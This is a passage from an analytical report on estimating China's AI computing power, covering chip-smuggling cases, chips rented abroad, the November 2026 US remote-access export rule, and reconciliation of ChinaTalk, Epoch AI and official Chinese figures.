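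None of these allegations has gone to trial. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder is awaiting trial, and that the former Supermicro employee and a Chinese executive whom prosecutors added to the case in December are at large. Farrell reports that the broker signed a plea agreement in September. The agreement strengthens the claim that a scheme existed, but the published allegations about its size still come from prosecutors.

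The evidence about Megaspeed's missing chips is contradictory. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia did not say how many it found there, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in congressional hearings that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He also said that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Inspectors cannot reliably count chips in closed boxes, and they can be misled even when the boxes are open, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas.

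*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two more Bloomberg findings that cast doubt on Nvidia's count. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also gave US officials a figure for its sales to Megaspeed through partners that was 50,000 chips too low. If Nvidia used the same sales records for its inspections, it could have found every chip listed while 50,000 others were elsewhere. But the undercount may match the earlier gap of 50,000 only by coincidence.

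Bloomberg also found that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. If these chips are included in the total of 136,000 and arrived after the inspections, they would explain about a third of the gap without any smuggling.

US authorities confirmed in November 2026 that they were criminally investigating Megaspeed (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). The Commerce Department put the company on its export restrictions list on 23 November (Barber, *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce*, 2026). Both steps suggest that officials take the allegations seriously, but they gave no chip count with either.

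The new evidence therefore does not justify replacing Epoch's estimate. The table shows how the estimate would change if different numbers of the missing Megaspeed chips had reached China, with the detection rate and the resale route unchanged.

| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China | Diversion median, H100e | Combined median, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 380,000 | about 560,000 |
| 25,000, the middle of Epoch's range | 530,000 | 660,000 |
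| All 50,000 | about 680,000 | about 760,000 |

Even fully resolving the questions about Megaspeed would change the combined estimate by only about 100,000 H100e in either direction. The December indictment makes the last two rows somewhat more likely than they looked in April.

### Larger claims from late 2026

Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If true, that would be more chips than in all 12 of Epoch's cases together, and about half of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips for both years. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. Prosecutors have not charged her, and no court document in the case gives this number.

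If the claim is accurate, a scheme this large would probably mean that reporters have now found more than the 25% of smuggling that Epoch assumed. It would therefore be a mistake to add these chips to Epoch's list and still divide by 25%, which would more than double the diversion estimate.

Taiwanese prosecutors have also brought charges over Nvidia B300 servers. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports that 74 servers reached China and that the authorities intercepted 56. At eight chips each, the 74 would hold 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e. But Morales values them at $4 million to $5 million each, which is closer to the price of a full rack of 72 chips. If they were racks, the total would be about 13,000 H100e. A compute estimate based on a correct server count can therefore still be wrong by a factor of nine.

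*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest recent estimate, more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips in China, based on SemiAnalysis data. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts this at up to 1.5 million GPUs, which would allow only 1,000 watts per chip. At the power figures Epoch uses for OpenAI, 1.5 GW would supply about 1 million H100s or 720,000 GB200s, which is between 1 million and 1.8 million H100e of computing power.

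The SemiAnalysis figure is much higher than Epoch's median, but it dates from November 2026, while Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at Epoch's estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, the total would have reached about 1.1 million by mid-November. The two estimates are compatible if most of the smuggled chips were older Hopper models. If at least half were Blackwells, as Epoch assumes for 2025, SemiAnalysis's figure implies roughly 1.5 million H100e. In that case, either smuggling sped up in 2026 or Epoch's median for the earlier years is too low.

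All of these figures count chips that arrived, some of which may no longer work. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

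## Chips abroad rented by Chinese companies

A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia never takes delivery of it, so US export controls mostly did not apply to the rental until November 2026. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. The controls covered only the sale of the chip to the data centre's owner, and an owner headquartered in Malaysia or Singapore could generally buy without a licence.

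Renting inside the United States was lawful for a different reason. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. BIS therefore has little power over it. Some past contracts abroad may still have been unlawful. In its new rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

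Counting chips by owner or by location leaves the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's total. A count by location, for example, treats the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, as Malaysian. Only a count by user would assign such chips to China, and cloud companies don't publish one. ChinaTalk asked the four largest US providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

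### King's upper and lower bounds

In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimated that Chinese companies were renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e abroad (King, 2026). King calculated the upper bound by taking all AI chips sold and subtracting those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
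| Remove buyers that don't offer cloud services, and sales to China | about 16 million |
| Remove compute set aside for US frontier developers | about 11 million |
| Sort through the unnamed buyers in Epoch AI's "Other" category | about 9 million |

Epoch AI's figures roughly match King's early steps. Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese companies together owned about 4 million H100e, which accounts for the drop from 20 to 16 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used about 4.5 million at the end of 2025. King subtracts about 5 million for these three, but she includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026.

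The upper bound is an estimate of how much compute was available to rent. It makes a Chinese total of 12 million very unlikely, but it gives no reason to think 5 million is more likely than 1 million, because customers worldwide rent from the same pool. The midpoint of King's range is therefore not a sensible best guess.

Even as a measure of availability, 9 million is probably too high. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and DeepMind used 1.58 million of them. Many of the other 3.4 million were either not yet running or being used for Google's own products, such as search. Epoch AI's median estimates leave only about 1.1 million for cloud customers running other models. If King subtracted only DeepMind's share of Google's chips, her total includes more than 2 million H100e that no outside customer could have rented. However, the bound covers only chips sold by the end of 2025, so it is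 not a limit on what Chinese companies could rent a year later.

The lower bound of 670,000 H100e is the amount that public reports suggest Chinese companies rent. It would add almost 60% to the 1.16 million that they owned at the end of 2025. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. That is a little surprising, since a total of reported deals should normally be too low. But the total could be too high for any given date, because companies announce contracts before the chips are running. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" Malaysian compute.

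### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk's Monte Carlo estimate of the chips Chinese companies rent abroad has a median of about 1.03 million H100e and a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk used tender documents and other reports to assign a range to each known project by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and to data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

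The ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's model. ChinaTalk could give a narrow range for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, because the chip count at its Indonesian site is confirmed, but it had to use a much wider range for Johor. A reliable count there would probably improve the estimate more than several new reports of small contracts. The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate in smuggling estimates, because nobody has a good way to measure what reporters miss. ChinaTalk considers Chinese use of neoclouds the least understood part.

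King cites ChinaTalk's result as similar to her own. Both rely on press reports about many of the same projects, so the similarity is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk's range also starts below King's lower bound, so even the total of reported rentals is uncertain.

A later estimate allows a rough comparison. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group founded by Konstantin Pilz, estimates that about 13% of China's remote access comes from data centres in the United States. Most of that is ByteDance, which the group expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. If ByteDance were the whole US share, the world total would be:

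60,000 ÷ 13% ≈ 460,000 chips ≈ 1.15 million H100e

The true total would be somewhat higher, since other Chinese companies rent in the United States too. It is also very uncertain, because the range for ByteDance alone is 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

Chinese companies seem able to use chips they rent abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk argues that they probably can't because the delay in sending data over long distances is too great. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so the distance to the customer matters little. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have done such training in Southeast Asia already. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article suggests that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which is more plausible.

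### Known contracts

Few of the known rentals have a published chip count. The table converts Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100e each.

| Customer | Location | Chips | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | about 37,500 | Contract reported in December 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | about 5,800 | Press report from November 2025 |
| ByteDance | United States | about 60,000 top Blackwells | about 150,000 (25,000 to 500,000) | Estimate for the end of 2026 |
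| Megaspeed's customers | Southeast Asia | up to 86,000 of various types | up to 190,000 | Chips that Nvidia found when it checked |

Tencent's contract with a Japanese cloud company is worth $1.2 billion, according to Tan. That works out to about $3.65 per H100e-hour if the contract lasts one year, or about $1.22 if it lasts three. The lower price is close to what Epoch AI assumed for Meta's contracts in 2025, so the deal probably runs for several years. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new compute in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

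Tan also argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are far too few to train a new frontier model. That may be true of the largest models of 2026, but DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and INF Tech's chips have almost three times as much computing power.

The Megaspeed figure is an upper limit. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the company builds data centres in Southeast Asia and sells the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. All 86,000 chips that Nvidia found could have been serving such customers, but no public record shows how many were. The conversion to H100e also assumes the same mix of chip models as Epoch AI's figure for the missing chips.

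The Tencent and INF Tech contracts add up to about 43,000 H100e, or 6% of King's lower bound, so most of the reported total must come from larger projects with less certain chip counts. Parekh summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found giant data centres across Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies.

### The November 2026 rule

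Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, which equals about 758 H100s or 200 B300s. In 8-bit speed, 200 B300s match only about 505 H100s, so the limit is tighter for the newest chips. The limit is low compared with the known contracts, and INF Tech's chips total more than seven times as much. But it still allows useful work, since 758 H800s could repeat DeepSeek's training of V3 in about five months.

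The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. Its rule contains several provisions meant to prevent easy ways around the threshold.

| Provision | How it works |
|---|---|
| Parent-company test | A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule treats other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. |
| Linked data centres | Sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system count together. |
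| Change of use | An owner that takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips needs a licence if it goes above the threshold. |
| Existing services | Data centres already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". |
| Five added countries | Advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customers are. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. |
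| Recommender systems | The data-centre licence requirement does not cover commercial systems that recommend products or posts. |

The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. Operators that miss the deadline mainly risk losing future chip supply, so those that already have all the chips they want may have less reason to comply than those still expanding.

The exemption for recommender systems could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, relies on such a system. The same chips can also train language models, so an outsider who knew the size of a ByteDance cluster would not know how much of it needed a licence.

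The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate those too by changing the legal definition of an export to include remote access. Cloud companies would then have to check whether their customers were restricted. The House passed one version in 2024 as part of a package that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised version, but the bill had not become law by November 2026. Tan favours restricting rentals in both places at once, because restricting only foreign data centres encourages Chinese companies to rent in the United States.

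### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters of the rule mostly argue that it makes little sense to ban selling a chip but allow renting it out. BIS adds that rented compute can train models for use in weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI. Tan notes that the rule could also strengthen the US position in negotiations, since a licence to buy chips such as the H200 is worth more to China if it can't rent better ones.

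Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, partly agreed. Rogelberg reports that he told a Senate committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But he called remote access "a feature of the last policy", while the rule's supporters consider it a loophole. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the United States gains by renting out chips than about how useful those chips are to China.

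*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) lists several gains from renting chips abroad to Chinese companies: American companies earn the profits, the US government can monitor what Chinese laboratories do and cut off their access almost at once, and China has slightly less reason to use its own chips.

The argument about monitoring is weaker than it sounds. Tan reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, although they technically could. US law allows the government to collect intelligence on foreigners from US providers, but this helps less with cloud companies owned in Malaysia or Singapore. The United States has now used much of its power to cut off access, which Tan points out it can use only once.

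China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. According to Tan, China makes 93% of the world's magnets. Data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking their customers. A large-scale switch is unlikely soon, because Chinese suppliers have few chips to export.

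The legal objections are mostly about how BIS made the rule and how it will apply. BIS issued it under a 2018 export control law, without prior notice or public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator with several connected data centres may find it hard to tell whether it has one system or many.

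### Early effects

The market began to change before the rule, when Nvidia told its cloud partners in early November that at least 51% of their overseas rentals had to go to non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

The rule itself seems to have stopped much new business. Moonshot cancelled its Indonesian contract. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. They count $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If the contracts ran for five to seven years at $2 per H100e-hour, that would be roughly 100,000 to 144,000 H100e, or 10% to 14% of ChinaTalk's median. This conversion is very rough because the contracts'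 actual terms are unknown.

Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule. If smugglers take some of them to China, researchers will need to subtract those chips from estimates of rented compute and add them to estimates of smuggled compute to keep the total correct.

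Rogelberg reports that Nanos and colleagues nevertheless expect large Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of foreign data centres between 2026 and 2029. That would require BIS to approve many licences, or Chinese companies to find arrangements that don't need licences.

### New records and hidden demand

BIS did not say how much computing was involved when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). BIS should soon have much better information, because data centres that want to keep large Chinese customers must apply for licences, and sellers must report exempt shipments to US-owned buyers in the five added countries. Data centres, chip exporters and foundries must also investigate who owns their customers.

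Outside researchers will probably see little of this information, because the applications and reports go to BIS and the findings about customers stay largely in company files. Public comments on the rule, due by 19 January 2027, may be more useful, since companies that object to the threshold may describe how much business it affects. BIS publishes the comments unless the sender marks them as confidential.

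Even BIS will have incomplete data, because Chinese companies can split their demand among unlinked data centres that each stay below the threshold. This could hide many small contracts but could not easily replace the large ones, because splitting ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million H100e into blocks of 758 H100s would take more than 1,350 separate sites. Customers can also hide their ownership behind shell companies, which would allow much larger rentals if the operator did not check them closely.

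Nanos and colleagues think Chinese companies could switch to training their models in China and using foreign chips mainly to serve users. Foreign rentals would then be a weaker indicator of how much compute China has for developing new models.

Chinese companies could also move their computing to the United States, where they can still legally rent chips or build data centres. Tan suggests that they have mostly avoided this because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily there. The chips would be closer to US authorities, but BIS would have no export records to count. It would also be hard to tell which rentals support Chinese AI development. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, and Rogelberg notes that some of the US rentals may not serve Chinese AI laboratories.

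## National totals for China from supply, demand and official statistics

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated China's AI compute at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate counts chips that China has imported, smuggled or made, as well as those that Chinese companies rent abroad. A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, which also came to about 2.8 million. The Chinese government's own totals convert to about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 2.6 million in September 2026.

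### Adding up the supply

Aqib Zakaria, who made the supply estimate for ChinaTalk, added four channels.

| Channel | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

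About 1.8 million of these H100e are in China. Legal imports and Huawei's chips account for 1.16 million, which is also Epoch AI's figure for what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. This match is expected because Zakaria took the import and Huawei numbers largely from Epoch's data. More than half of his total comes from smuggled and rented chips, for which the evidence is weakest. The total would be about 3.05 million if he had used Epoch's median for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's.

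The range for the total is wider than it needs to be. Its limits are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends (1.75 million) and the four high ends (4.82 million), so the true total could reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the 90% range is roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some errors may even cancel out, for example if smugglers took chips to China that ChinaTalk counts as rented in Malaysia.

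### Estimating demand

Nick Corvino made the second estimate for ChinaTalk by counting workloads instead of chips:

1. Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock for inference.
2. Only about 55% of deployed inference chips are working at a given moment, because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for busy periods. Dividing by 55% gives 431,000 H100e.
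3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% use, or 2,336 hours per chip, which gives 128,000 H100e.
4. Together these make a minimum installed base of about 558,000 H100e.
5. Dividing by 20%, to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or otherwise idle, gives 2.8 million.

Corvino acknowledges that his inputs are rough. He estimates that business customers, the largest inference category, need about 50,000 H100e. He started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, processing those minimum amounts would take about 41,000 H100e. He then guessed how much other American providers add, and set Chinese demand at 40% of the US total. The 50,000 figure implies a US total of 125,000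 H100e, about two-thirds of which is guesswork. He is least confident in the 45,000 H100e he allows for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

Corvino estimates China's training compute by scaling up from DeepSeek's V3 run, which he adjusts to 4.2 million GPU-hours. His total of 298 million GPU-hours equals about 71 such runs, spread over five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones, five state or military users and various makers of video, image and driving models. That total is probably too low. Zhipu's accounts suggest that it rented around 18,000 H100e for research in 2025, if it paid $2 per H100e-hour. That would be 14% of Corvino's national training pool, and Zhipu isn't one of his five major laboratories. Even at $3 an hour, its share would be almost 10%.

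### The 20% step

Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, so only the compute in use should be divided by it. But the 558,000 H100e already include idle chips, because Corvino raised the inference figure to cover chips waiting for requests and the training figure to cover clusters between runs. Dividing that total by 20% counts much of the same idle capacity again.

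To correct this, one can average the training hours over the whole year:

298 million H100e-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 34,000 H100e

237,000 + 34,000 = 271,000 H100e working

271,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

| Share of chips working | Corvino's method (558,000 ÷ share) | Working compute only (271,000 ÷ share) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

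A total of 2.8 million would mean that only about 10% of China's compute is in use at a given moment, the bottom of Corvino's range.

Reading the 20% as the share of chips in service, whether busy or not, could justify the original calculation, but it would also mean that four out of five Chinese chips were in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's figures imply that 60% to 80% of the world's AI compute was running at the end of 2025. Dividing the 558,000 by those shares gives only 700,000 to 930,000 H100e, less than China had acquired from legal imports and Huawei alone.

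The 20% may also be too low. Corvino took it from conversations and from a range that other people commonly propose, and some of those people may, like the Tencent manager, have counted slow-running chips as idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) describes 40% to 50% of rated speed as fairly good for a training cluster. If some of Corvino's range reflects slow running, the share of chips at work is higher than 20% and the total is below 1.4 million.

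### How much the agreement proves

Corvino and Zakaria say they did not compare numbers until both had finished, so there is no reason to suspect that one fitted his answer to the other's. But the agreement is very weak evidence, because Corvino's total varies from 1.9 to 5.6 million across the range he gives for a single input, and he would have appeared to confirm almost any supply estimate in between. If he had divided the working compute by the same 20%, the two totals would have differed by a factor of two.

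The corrected demand figure doesn't refute the supply estimate either. Corvino's definition covers chips that China has bought, which would exclude rented ones. Without rented chips, the supply estimate is 1.8 million H100e, reasonably close to the demand figure of 1.4 million. But some of the workloads he counts may run on rented chips abroad, in which case the right comparison is the full 2.8 million. And if he has missed a large workload or underestimated training, the demand figure should rise. The method can probably rule out a Chinese total of 10 million H100e, but it can't rule out much else.

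ChinaTalk's later article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, repeats a total of "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million" and does not revisit the 20%.

### The government's figures

Chinese officials publish a figure for "intelligent computing capacity", the combined speed of the country's AI hardware, in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second). The figure means little without knowing the bit length of the numbers the hardware processes, and that bit length has changed within the official series. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 EFLOPS for all types of computing at the end of 2024, measured with 32-bit numbers. AI accounted for 90 EFLOPS of that total, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). CAICT gives 788 EFLOPS for AI in June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers.

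IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's total AI compute for 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, as Gu reported. This suggests that nearly all of the apparent ninefold increase in six months came from the change of format.

Later figures all seem to be for 16-bit numbers. The National Data Administration labels its figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 as 16-bit, and Xinhua (2026) labels the industry ministry's June 2026 total the same way. The ministry's totals for March and September 2026 come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and from Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. Neither article gives a number format, but both totals fit the same series.

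An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. If China's other chips also run half as fast in 16-bit numbers, as most do, the conversion is:

H100e = official total ÷ 990 trillion operations per second

| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100e | Increase since the previous quarter (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.07 million | 0.27 million |
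| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 0.54 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 0.30 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 0.31 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 0.41 million |

(The September 2025 figure comes from the ministry's statement that capacity grew by 146% in the following year.)

The conversion could be too high. If the statistics are based on every chip's doubled speed from its maker's brochure, the December 2025 total would be only about 800,000 H100e.

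### What the official total covers

CAICT's 2021 white paper counted large, centralised computing facilities and left out desktop computers, phones and edge devices. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023 年）* (2023) estimated the world's AI compute by multiplying each year's AI server shipments by the average speed of a server and adding up about six years of results. The current Chinese total appears beside a count of racks in use, so it probably covers AI servers in data centres on Chinese territory. If so, it leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan.

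That difference in scope explains most of the gap between the official 1.61 million H100e and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China is 1.8 million, or about 1.37 million without smuggled ones, and the official figure lies between the two. On this conversion, the official 1,590 EFLOPS need not change Zakaria's estimate. A reader asked under his article whether it did, and the comments show no reply from him.

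The match is probably a little lucky, because the official total seems to include hardware that private estimates omit and probably leaves out many smuggled chips. CAICT cites IDC's count of 2.7 million accelerator cards sold in China in 2024, of which about 820,000 were Chinese and almost 1.9 million were foreign. For roughly the same year, Epoch AI estimates 1.09 million H20s and 169,000 smuggled chips. The other 600,000 or so foreign cards were probably less powerful ones for graphics or light inference, which would add more to a count of cards than to computing power.

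Officials also can't observe all of the capacity they report. In December 2025, the national monitoring platform could track 857 EFLOPS and assign work to 96 EFLOPS, according to Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. If those figures are also measured at 16-bit precision, the platform could track 54% of the official total and assign work to 6%. Officials presumably counted the untracked capacity using company reports or shipment data.

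State bodies sometimes give different totals. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave a national total of 2.4 million petaFLOPS for June 2026, 10% more than the ministry's total for the same date. The difference equals more than 200,000 H100e, about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of all smuggled chips.

The growth figures also need caution. According to the official series, China added about 540,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's production for the whole year. Operators may have installed a backlog of chips, or the statistics may have begun to cover more data centres. The increase of about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026 is easier to explain. Three-quarters of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production is 660,000 H100e, and legal H200s could add as many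 as 126,000. Smaller Chinese designers and smugglers would have to supply the remaining 230,000 or so, which is plausible. If Huawei has produced less than Epoch expects, the official growth again looks too fast.

The ministry also reported that 71.4% of the country's data-centre racks were occupied in June 2026. The figure covers all kinds of computing, and an occupied rack can hold idle chips, so it can't replace Corvino's 20%.

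China's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That is about 9.9 million H100e in the same units. Meeting the target by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 37% a year from September 2026, far below the recent rate.

### Daily token counts

The government also reports how many tokens Chinese AI models process. The head of the National Data Administration said that daily use passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion in early 2024 (Chen, 2026, *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*). Under Corvino's article, a reader of ChinaTalk pointed out that this seems to require far more chips than China has. With Corvino's own rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour:

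140 trillion ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 7.3 million H100e

That is 31 times the compute he thinks is running inference, and more than twice ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese chips, including rented ones. The comments contain no reply from Corvino to this question either.

The likely explanation is that 0.8 million tokens an hour is much too slow a rate for most of these tokens. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3. A chip that sustained the average speed of DeepSeek's H800s in training, about 340 trillion operations per second, would process about 16.5 million tokens an hour.

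| Tokens per H100e-hour | H100e needed for 140 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 7.3 million |
| 5 million | 1.2 million |
| 16.5 million | 350,000 |

The fast rate is realistic mainly for input, because a chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once. Output is slower because the model generates it one token at a time. The official count doesn't separate input from output, but input probably makes up most of the total, since AI agents reprocess long prompts at every step. Even the fast rate may be too low where a system can reuse work from an earlier step. Smaller models would also need less compute per token.

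The token figures are also inconsistent. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports that daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end. Officials called this growth exponential, and at a constant growth rate the average for the year would be about 21 trillion a day. But *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports that a national survey found about 21,100 trillion tokens for all of 2025, or 58 trillion a day. Either most of the growth came early in the year, or the survey counted more kinds of use.

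Even if the token counts are right, they are a poor guide to the number of chips. Daily tokens grew about a hundredfold during 2025, while China's AI compute roughly doubled, based on IDC's figure for 2024 and the official one for 2025. Corvino's scenarios for the end of 2026 assume that the number of chips must grow in proportion to inference, so five times as much inference would require 11 million H100e in total. Growth in 2025 suggests that Chinese companies can process far more tokens without anything like a proportional increase in chips.

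More recent counts are vague. In July 2026 Xinhua put daily use at several hundred trillion tokens, while CAICT's deputy head still cited the March figure, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026).

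## How export controls change what can be measured

Export controls are part of the reason estimates of China's compute have such wide ranges. A Chinese company that could once buy an Nvidia chip openly may now smuggle it, rent it abroad or buy a Huawei chip instead, and all three leave poorer records than a legal Nvidia sale. The controls also affect how chipmakers design their products and what people are willing to disclose. But they create some records that would not otherwise exist.

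### From recorded to hidden channels

The top of ChinaTalk's 90% range is 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports and seven times the bottom for smuggled chips. The last column of the table shows the range each ratio gives when 100,000 H100e is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| Channel | 90% range, H100e | Top ÷ bottom | Range for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 | 83,000 to 120,000 |
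| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 | 71,000 to 140,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 | 58,000 to 173,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 7.0 | 38,000 to 264,000 |

If a control moves 100,000 H100e from legal sales to smuggling, outsiders can estimate the amount only to within a factor of 2.6, rather than to within about 20%. Smuggling and rental make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total but account for about three-quarters of the combined width of the four ranges.

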